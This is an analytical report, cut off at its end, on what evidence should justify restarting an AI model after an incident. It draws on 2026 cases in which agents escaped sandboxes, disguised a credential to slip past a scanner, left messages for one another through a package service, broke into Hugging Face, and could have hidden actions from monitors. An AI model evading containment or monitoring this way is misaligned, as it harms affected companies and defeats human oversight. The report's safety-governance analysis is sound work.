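# Evidential standards for returning a suspect AI model to service after an incident

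## What it means to return a suspect AI model to service

Returning a suspect AI model to service means putting it back to work after an incident has given people reason to distrust it. The model may have caused the incident, or it may only be related to the model that did. Its developer has switched it off or restricted what it can do, and someone has to decide whether to let it work again, for whom, and with what access. An evidential standard is a rule about what evidence, and how much of it, would justify that decision. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked with such rules for decades. AI models are harder to assess than a grounded aircraft in one respect, because a model may recognize that it is being inspected and behave differently as a result.

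### How models are made, and how they come to be related

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Such a model is a neural network, in practice an enormous list of numbers (the weights) that together turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers first train the network on a vast collection of text, nudging the weights until the predictions improve. The product of this stage is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of behaving. Fine-tuning comes next: more training, on a smaller and chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. (The full record of one attempt, with the model's reasoning text and its actions, is a rollout.)

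AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. They also pick up some bad habits from it, such as reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without achieving what the task was for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking among the growing risks. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can later go back to one or start a new branch of training from it.

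When a model causes an incident, related models may share the fault. Suppose a developer builds a coding agent and a customer-service assistant from one base model, and the coding agent breaks into somebody's computer system. If the base model already had the tendency to do that, the assistant may have it too. If the tendency came from the coding agent's reinforcement learning, say from tasks that rewarded breaking the rules, the assistant is probably fine, but a second coding agent trained on the same tasks is now in question, even if it has a different base model. An earlier checkpoint of the first coding agent may or may not predate the tendency. Until someone finds out where the tendency came from, nobody can say with much confidence which related models are suspect.

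In this example, the coding agent is the incident model, the one that carried out the unauthorized action. A sibling model shares a base model, training data or training method with the incident model. A suspect model is any model that people have withdrawn or doubt because it took part in the incident or is related to the incident model.

A model can be related to the one that caused an incident without having taken part in it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the activity to one of several research models whose reinforcement learning it had begun in May and June. OpenAI wrote that Astra, a different model it was then preparing, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The statement covers Astra's participation, but not whether Astra had data or training tasks in common with the incident model.

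### Takeover attempts

A takeover attempt is an effort by an AI system to gain unauthorized control over people, institutions or infrastructure, in a way that would prevent the people responsible for the system from taking that control back. Steps might include copying its weights to an outside computer, disabling the software that monitors it, or secretly acquiring computing power.

The nearest established term is loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes his definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. He separates accidental cases, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can oversee them, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. A takeover attempt is adversarial,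 which changes what a safe return would require. After an accident, it may be enough to disable the mechanism that let the interactions escalate. Gruetzemacher argues that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices or use deception to resist removal. He therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax containment, since otherwise they would have to start again. Responders following this order would need a way to establish that the threat had gone, but he sets aside the role of evaluations.

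No confirmed takeover attempt is on record. The nearest evidence is the unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026. These were milder in an important respect, because in the cases that OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes, the model got around restrictions to finish a task somebody had given it. Any standard for returning a model to service after a takeover attempt therefore has to be extrapolated from lesser incidents and from other industries.

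### Three hypotheses about a suspect model

When people suspect a model, they suspect that it has a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A model can have a disposition to seize control even if those conditions have never come up, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. A spotless history therefore doesn't rule out the disposition.

Three hypotheses cover the ground:

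- **The model is sound.** It lacks the disposition.
- **The disposition is open.** The model has it, and ordinary tests bring it out.
- **The disposition is hidden.** The model has it, but acts on it only under rare conditions, or only when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

An open disposition is a manageable problem. Testers run the model through situations like the one in the incident, see the behavior, and keep the model out of service. A hidden disposition is hard to tell from soundness because both would produce nearly the same test results. Passing every test is therefore strong evidence against an open disposition but almost no evidence against a hidden one.

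A disposition can stay hidden in two ways, which call for different remedies. First, it may depend on something rare. If the behavior appears in one rollout out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 independent rollouts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a model that handles a million tasks a day would show it about ten times daily. This involves no deception, and more testing or better-aimed testing will eventually find the behavior.

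The other way is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind do not help much, since each gives the model another chance to recognize a test. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warned in *Deployment corrections* that a deceptive model might work out that it was under evaluation or monitoring and "play along" until it could get past the checks. A version of this concern has since appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document on how the company means to meet its legal duties. The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory. The top tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring its behavior and reasoning text could not reliably detect, or rule out, evasion of human control. A clean monitoring record for such a model would be very weak evidence that it was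 safe.

### Three grounds for a return

A developer who wants a suspect model back can argue for it on three grounds, and each needs different evidence.

The most ambitious option is to clear the model, which means showing that it lacks the disposition. This requires ruling out a hidden disposition as well as an open one, so this approach involves the full difficulty just described.

Another option is to repair the model. Here the developer concedes that the model had the disposition, retrains it, and argues that the disposition is gone. This requires knowing what the fault was, or at least having a way to bring it out before the repair and look for it again afterwards. Training that punishes a behavior wherever testers can see it might remove the underlying disposition, or might only teach the model to hide it in those situations. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about capabilities.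 Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method based on people's ratings, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the dangerous capability, which may still be there.

The remaining ground for returning a model to service is restriction. The developer leaves open whether the model has the disposition and argues that, with fewer users, tools or permissions and closer monitoring, it could not do much harm even if it did. The evidence then concerns these safeguards more than the model, which often makes testing easier because engineers can attack the safeguards repeatedly and see whether they hold. The developer's claim still needs testing, especially where the incident consisted of a model getting past a safeguard.

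In practice, a return to service can rest on more than one ground. In 2026, OpenAI paused an internal model because the model had worked around the limits of its environment. The company retrained it, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited internal access. OpenAI said the retraining reduced the model's tendency to take unwanted actions. The return relied on both repair and restriction, and OpenAI did not claim to have cleared the model.

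### Levels of service

"Back in service" can mean very different things, and evidence that is sufficient for one level of service may be far from sufficient for another. Five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | Who uses the model | What the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | A few researchers who study the model itself | An isolated test environment |
| Limited internal use | Selected staff, under monitoring | Some company code and systems |
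| Selected outside users | Customers on an approved list | Narrow tasks, with caps on volume |
| General release without tools | Anyone | Text in and text out |
| General release with tools | Anyone | The web, code execution, other software, for hours at a time |

A developer that controls access to a model can choose restrictions between these levels. O'Brien and colleagues list several: capping the number of prompts, shortening the text the model can take in at once, filtering outputs, forbidding high-stakes uses, withholding tools, and limiting how far the model may set its own sub-goals. A restricted return puts the model back in service with several of them in force. These limits don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models.

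The uses in the table that look least dangerous are less safe than they seem. A model used inside its developer's network may be able to reach the code, the credentials and the training runs of its successors. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its leading models, which it considered the riskiest workloads because they can combine advanced capabilities with tools and sensitive systems. The break-in at Hugging Face also arose during testing and training, before any release. The value of restricting a model to internal use therefore depends on what the model can access.

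### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a model should return to service, whatever grounds its developer gives. Behavioral tests record what the model does in chosen situations. Investigators can also inspect the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activity while it runs, for traces of the disposition that its behavior might not show. They can review the training data and training record for anything that could have taught the model the behavior, and try to determine whether it did. Provenance checks trace the model's parent models, data, training steps and custody to establish whether it is related to the incident model. A developer can assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

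### What existing frameworks require

*Deployment corrections* is an early attempt to say what should happen after a developer pulls a model. O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, borrowed their scheme from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, execute the correction, then recover. They discuss recovery briefly, recommending a process for authorizing re-deployment with extensive testing, ideally by outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults). They ask for an "extremely high bar" where a model is demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. Developers are also advised to write exceptions into their service contracts so that uptime guarantees don't pressure them to restore a dangerous model. The paper accepts that some models should never return to service, such as a base model that turns out to seek power once it has access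 to outside resources.

The paper does not specify how high the standard is or what would meet it. Its hypothetical cases show where this gap starts to matter. In one, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's product. That company obtains the leaked model, trains its defenses against it, tests that the problem is fixed, perhaps has outsiders certify the result, and restores service. This case is straightforward because the company has the attack and can run it again.

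In another case, a user asks an instance of "Model D" to develop a universal antiviral. The instance concludes that it needs more computing power and hijacks requests meant for other copies of the model. The developer shuts Model D down, cancels the fine-tuning runs it had planned, and declines to fall back on any earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could do the same. It also presses other companies to withhold internet access from every existing model trained with more than 70 percent of Model D's compute until somebody designs a suitable evaluation for deceptive and power-seeking behavior. Models thus become suspect because of their ancestry or their scale alone. Model D is still off when the case ends, and clearing it or any of the other suspect models would require a test that does not exist yet, one that a model could not "play along" with.

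Three years later, OpenAI's published policy has more procedures but no separate test for returning a model to service. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company investigates an incident's root cause, scope and impact, then works on longer-term solutions. If a serious incident undermines the reasons for having accepted the risks of a model that falls under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to a new risk assessment and an updated report. The general test for deployment requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be acceptable, with a margin, and that the company write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The framework also serves as OpenAI's compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The duties it derives from them concern assessing risks, securing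 models and reporting, and include no criterion for restarting a withdrawn model.

Unlike a new model, a suspect model has an incident that needs explaining. Using one test for all models has some merit, since the remaining risk is surely what matters in the end, but the general test doesn't specify how much the incident should weigh against good evaluation results.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and would revise its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It did not say how strong the evidence had to be or what would count as evidence. In September OpenAI added that it would respond where proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. This implies that work could resume once the safeguards were sufficient,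 even if the model's disposition remained entirely unknown.

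## How AI developers restored models after incidents in 2026

OpenAI's published policies contain no separate test for restarting a withdrawn model, so the best guide to its standard is what it did in the summer and fall of 2026. The company paused work several times in those months, mostly because AI agents had got past its restrictions. In one case it then brought back the model that had misbehaved, but more often it resumed a set of evaluations or a training program.

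### The long-running model

The first example is the internal model mentioned earlier, which OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) so that it could. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a credential to fetch other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised the credential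 to get it past the scanner. Its comments to the user and its reasoning text both described this explicitly, so at least this part of its disposition was not hidden.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model further. Its models had been recalling instructions less reliably as a rollout went on, and training on recall kept the model aligned through longer rollouts. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows whole runs and can pause a session for the user to review. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue.

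OpenAI then reran the model, with the new safeguards in place, in a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started logging into other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to log into machines that belonged to other employees. In another missed case, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The low severity of that case was partly luck, because the command timed out.

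The replay is the closest thing in OpenAI's record to a return-to-service test, but it tested the monitor rather than the model. The model kept taking misaligned actions during the replay, and the safeguards detected more of them. OpenAI did not report the number of environments, the catch rate or a pass mark. It noted in a footnote that the replayed rollouts "are not guaranteed to pursue the same misaligned action every time", because of randomness and because engineers could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. This is a minor problem when testing a monitor, since it leaves fewer bad actions to catch. It would be a much bigger problem when using a replay to clear the model, because a run without misaligned actions might be due to chance rather than a change in the model.

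After the replay, OpenAI restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. By July 20, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had kept tuning them because the first version was deliberately conservative and interrupted people too often. OpenAI said the tuning did not weaken the safeguards, but it did not report running the replay again on the tuned version.

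OpenAI has not said whether this model was related to the one that led the break-in at Hugging Face that same month. Both were internal models, and persistence was a prominent trait of both. The dates suggest that they were separate models, because OpenAI announced around the third week of May that the long-running model had disproved a mathematical conjecture, while training runs for the other began during May and June. Separate models can still share a base model or training tasks. If these two did, OpenAI had restored a model related to the one in the Hugging Face incident a few weeks before anyone knew about that incident.

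### A restart that failed within a day

The break-in followed a restart that had appeared safe. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble to Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to agents in its isolated environments. In May, agents in training runs began using the service to leave notes for one another, although they were supposed to work separately, and by May 26 they had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

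On July 4, heavy agent activity brought the service down. Responders investigated the next day and found evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service over July 5 and 6 with the known weaknesses blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

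Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet again through a separate weakness, unknown to OpenAI, in the same service. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found the connection on July 20.

Engineers restarted the service on July 7 on the evidence that they had found the ways out and closed them. This was weak evidence even about the environment, because closing a known route shows very little about the routes that nobody has found. The failed attempts on July 6 would have looked reassuring, but agents got through the service two days later.

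The larger gap was that OpenAI put the same research model back to work before it understood that its agents habitually looked for ways out and told each other about them. The people leading the July 5 response did not know what the message board signified. OpenAI later noted that the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model trained while the first board was open. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages but did not change what the model had learned in training.

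This restart is the most informative on record because its outcome is known. A developer repaired the environment without changing the model and learned the outcome within about a day.

### One model locked away, another left on sale

Two models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the main one Internal Model 1, or IM1. It was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and only a small number of employees used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that OpenAI was selling to the public.

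OpenAI took IM1 out of use within days. It blocked ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down the workloads of IM1's family and locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of IM1 and the models derived from it, though a further checkpoint turned up on July 29. In updates to its first public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

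The technical report also sets out OpenAI's conditions for switching models back on. OpenAI decides separately for each workload, subject to guardrails covering the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review. These guardrails restrict a model from outside or monitor it while it works, but the conditions do not include a finding that the model lacks the disposition.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the incident. One of its agents tested exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository. Another reproduced an attack that IM1's agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face production server, though its attempts to go further failed. A third copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Sol's agents also used the message board. Under this report's definitions, Sol is therefore a suspect model, and arguably an incident model, but it stayed commercially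 available. OpenAI did not publish a reasoned decision to keep it in service, so the case for doing so has to be inferred from how the company distinguished the incident from ordinary use.

OpenAI said that IM1 had driven most of the activity, and that Sol had run in the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests and with other safeguards reduced. Customers get the model with those protections on. OpenAI later found that its customer safeguards would have flagged the riskiest outputs from the evaluation. It also tested "auto-review", an optional arrangement in which a second model checks certain actions before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each rollout OpenAI tried it on.

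After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. This rate "can drop over 100x" with the production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) and the production system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it).

If that figure holds up, it is a large effect and good news for customers. But it comes from preliminary experiments, and "can drop" suggests the best result more than the typical one. OpenAI did not name the model it tested, so the figure may not describe Sol. It also did not give the starting rate. If the model compromised infrastructure in 20 percent of runs under the bare research setup, a hundredfold drop would still leave two runs in every thousand. That risk is small for one user but more significant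 for a service that handles many difficult tasks.

The result can't clear the model, because the comparison changes the setup around the model and leaves the weights alone. Without the production setup, the same weights produce the behavior at the full baseline rate. OpenAI measured the effect of a safeguard, which supports returning the model to service on grounds of restriction, for users who have that safeguard. The figure doesn't apply to customers who build products on the model, when they supply a different harness and different instructions.

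OpenAI's own account of the long-running model gives a further reason for caution. That model had disregarded an instruction about where to post its results, and OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as rollouts grew longer. Because a system prompt is also an instruction, its protection might be weakest on long, hard tasks, where agents were also most likely to join the message board. OpenAI did not report how the hundredfold figure changes with task length.

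In OpenAI's defense, a disposition that appears only under conditions customers never encounter does them no harm, and Sol's role was far smaller than IM1's. But the argument from the production setup would apply equally to IM1 if OpenAI ran it with the same harness and prompt, and OpenAI locked IM1 away. The setup therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently. IM1's larger role is surely part of the reason. The cost of withdrawal probably is too, since pulling a commercial model costs more than shutting down a prototype with a handful of users. That cost may be sensible to weigh, but it isn't evidence about Sol.

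On July 19, agents from a third model used material left behind by the earlier activity to regain administrator access to Artifactory, then took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This was another internal model, from the same family as Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face. That is consistent with the technical report, because the July 19 activity targeted OpenAI's own systems, but it omits that a model related to Astra had done something comparable. OpenAI's answer in the technical report was that the related model had different post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the base model), "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". This argument is reasonable if the fault came from post-training. But some behavior may be shaped elsewhere,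 so the argument needs evidence of where this fault came from.

### The August pause

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. On August 7, after concluding that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, it also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

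On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Both the incident and Astra's capabilities contributed to the decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined their urgency. A pause made because of a model's capabilities has little to do with whether any model has misbehaved.

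The terms for resuming were mostly about infrastructure. Workloads had to move into stronger sandboxes with tighter network limits. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above used tools. Detectors first read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

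OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training to assess model behavior and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Unlike the other conditions, this one made a restart depend, at least partly, on how the models were disposed to behave. OpenAI again published no threshold.

### The September pause

By September 20 OpenAI was again training its most capable models, and one of them bypassed its internet restrictions. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could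 not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so.

The second assumption held up better on the day of the incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reported that monitoring detected the contact about 15 minutes after it happened, and that a reviewer was looking at it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours because it did not stop automatically and there was confusion over whether it should have. OpenAI searched further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means, some of which its monitoring had rated less severe than it should have. Some alerts recorded an attempt as failed because the agent didn't get the information it was after, even though its requests had left the sandbox.

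OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, presented this as a sign that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had been insufficient. OpenAI would end the pause only after it had validated that the gap was closed and red-teamed the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. OpenAI said the model had behaved this way even though the reward signal was already penalizing the behavior correctly, which suggests that penalizing what a model did may not be enough to repair it.

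The red-teaming was much more demanding than any reported for the July 7 restart. OpenAI had teams of agents built on its most capable models try to break out of copies of its research infrastructure. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the agents an advantage by supplying source code, configurations and notes on possible weaknesses, and that in some scenarios they started with full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process).

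OpenAI fixed flaws that had let agents escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. It also cut its leading models off from the live internet during training and built an offline substitute where they could still learn to browse and search. On October 1, 11 days after the incident, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models.

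OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, three weeks after the restart. As the title indicates, OpenAI based its case for resuming on the security of the training environment. It acknowledges at the start of the post that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so the case could hardly rest on their being aligned.

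This is fairly strong evidence about containment. A red team that finds nothing may be bad at its job, but this one showed that it could find serious flaws. OpenAI's conclusion was narrower than it may sound. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would detect. In September the monitors detected the breach, but the agent still had more than two hours to act. OpenAI said it had also improved its shutdown systems.

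The monitors have also had weaknesses. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

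### Anthropic

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviors that might require such a pause. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had announced its own pauses in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's August pause, these steps mainly suspended kinds of work rather than particular models.

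### Containment, monitoring and disposition

Most of the evidence OpenAI published to support its restarts concerned containment and monitoring. OpenAI based the July 7 restart on a repaired service and the October 1 restart on a red-teamed network. The replay tested a monitor, and the hundredfold figure came from measuring a harness and a prompt.

In some cases, OpenAI did consider evidence about a model's disposition. It gave the long-running model further training and reported that better results on the evaluations built from its incidents were associated with safer behavior in use, but it gave no figures. For the August hold on the largest training run, OpenAI asked for evidence of alignment. It also reviewed past rollouts and found that certain kinds of cheating had become more common during training that contributed to IM1. In the two most serious cases, the published evidence about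 disposition gave reasons to keep the models out of service: this finding for IM1, and indifference to a correct penalty for the September model. Other work resumed on the basis of containment. OpenAI's announcements up to October 23 do not report that either model has returned to service.

Containment is easier to test than a model's disposition, which is a good reason to rely on it, but the disposition determines how often the model tries to escape. If a sandbox stops 999 out of 1,000 escape attempts, each independent of the others, and the agents inside try ten times a year, the chance of a breach that year is about 1 percent. If they try a thousand times, it is about 63 percent. The risk is higher with real agents, because they learn from failed attempts and, as in July, pass on what they learn. A developer who relies on a sandbox to restart work is therefore also relying on an estimate,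 written down or not, of how hard the model will try to escape.

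## How strong the evidence must be

A developer can err by returning a suspect model that has the disposition or by keeping out a sound one. No realistic amount of evidence can rule out both mistakes, so how much is enough depends on how bad each would be. Decision theory expresses this as a rule with three inputs.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability, given everything known so far, that the model has the disposition. Let L be the expected loss from returning a model that has it, and B the benefit of returning one that doesn't. Both are relative to leaving the model switched off, and both should include effects on everyone, not just the developer.

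L is an average over possible outcomes, because a model with the disposition might never meet the conditions that trigger it, or the safeguards might stop it. If such a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster a million times as bad as B is good, and otherwise does no harm, L is 10,000 times B.

Returning the model brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL. It is worth doing only if pL is smaller than (1 − p)B, or equivalently if

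p/(1 − p) < B/L

The left side is the odds that the model has the disposition. For example, a 20 percent probability gives odds of 0.25, or one to four.

B is also the loss from wrongly keeping a sound model out of service, since people go without B while the model is off. The loss is small if another model can do the same work. It can be large if the model was doing something important, such as safety work. For example, withdrawing a sound model from OpenAI's red team of AI agents could have left flaws in the sandboxes for other agents to find.

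Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described the "therapeutic threshold" in 1975, the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for people who have the disease and the harm is what it does to people who don't. If withdrawing the model is the treatment, its benefit is avoiding L and its harm is forgoing B, so the formula gives the same rule in another form, that a developer should keep the model out when p is above 1/(1 + L/B).

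The threshold for acting also varies widely between medical cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts treating malaria with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. Withdrawing a model that might attempt a takeover is more like treating malaria, so it may be justified even when an attempt is not very probable.

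Pauker and Kassirer defined their threshold for a clinician with no further tests available, and the same condition applies here. If another month of testing could change the decision, and a month without the model would do little harm, the developer should run the tests before applying the rule.

### How much evidence the rule demands

Bayes' rule connects the decision to the evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied or divided by a likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives an example from criminal law in which the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. A hair match is 40 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent, and a DNA match is 200 times more likely. If the two matches are independent, the odds of guilt become 40 × 200/1,000, or 8 to 1.

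For a suspect model, the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is sound than if it has the disposition. Evidence of soundness lowers the odds of the disposition, so here one divides:

new odds = prior odds / likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators judge a sibling model 20 percent likely to share the incident model's disposition, and L is 10,000 times B. The prior odds are 0.25, and the rule requires the new odds to be below 1/10,000. The evidence must therefore favor soundness by a factor of more than 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500. Evidence that strong would lower the probability of the disposition from 20 percent to about 0.01 percent.

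A likelihood ratio of 2,500 is hard to reach. Even if a sound model were certain to produce the evidence, the chance of a model with the disposition producing it would have to be less than 1 in 2,500. If one in a hundred models with the disposition could look sound throughout the investigation, the ratio could not exceed 100.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same decision rule for releasing AI models and works out what it implies for testing. In its example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, so the evidence must raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would misbehave in one trial out of 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often, this takes 9,204 independent trials without a failure. A factor of 2,500 would take about 15,600 trials,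 or about 156,000 if both rates of misbehavior were ten times lower. All these figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in service, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

The table gives the likelihood ratio needed for other priors and other stakes.

| Prior probability of the disposition | L is 10 times B | L is 100 times B | L is 10,000 times B | L is 1,000,000 times B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
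| 1% | None needed | 1.01 | 101 | 10,101 |
| 5% | None needed | 5.3 | 526 | 52,632 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

The evidence needed rises in direct proportion to L/B. It also rises with the prior, and steeply when the prior is high. Going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the requirement by nine. It is therefore worth finding out how a model is related to the incident model before testing it. If this lowers the prior from 20 to 1 percent, the remaining evidence has to be only about a twenty-fifth as strong.

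### What restriction does to the requirement

Restricting a model's use lowers L but usually lowers B as well, so the evidence needed falls only if L falls by a larger proportion than B.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) illustrates the problem using a simple mathematical model of delegating to an AI system that may be aligned or harmful. In one version, a hospital knows that 30 percent of its patients need a treatment, but not which ones. If it lets the AI system choose 10 percent of patients for treatment, an aligned system picks people who need it, and a misaligned one picks people who don't. The cap reduces the damage (L) and the benefit (B) by the same proportion, so L/B doesn't change, and the sibling would still need evidence worth a factor of 2,500.

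Real restrictions can do better than this because they can target the steps that make a takeover attempt dangerous. Cutting off internet access, for example, makes it much harder for a model to copy its weights elsewhere but barely affects its ability to summarize documents. Suppose a developer returns the sibling only to selected staff on an isolated network, and this cuts the benefit to a tenth and the expected loss to a thousandth. L is then 100 times B, and a factor of 25 is enough. Even a simple cap on volume might reduce L more than B if a takeover required long stretches of uninterrupted work.

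OpenAI's restarts in 2026 mostly took this route, using sandboxes and monitors to reduce L while p stayed largely unknown.

### Comparison with legal standards of proof

Courts have long had to decide how strong evidence must be. Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote for the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas* that standards of proof "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. He described a continuum with three main levels. Most civil disputes use the balance of probabilities (called the preponderance of the evidence in the US), which splits the risk roughly equally. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all the risk on the state. Clear and convincing evidence lies in between.

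Lawyers disagree about whether to attach numbers to these standards. For those who would, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives typical values of over 50 percent for the balance of probabilities, about 75 to 80 percent for clear and convincing evidence, and over 95 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Each value is the right threshold for some ratio of the harm from wrongly accepting a claim to the harm from wrongly rejecting it. The table applies these thresholds to the claim that the sibling is sound.

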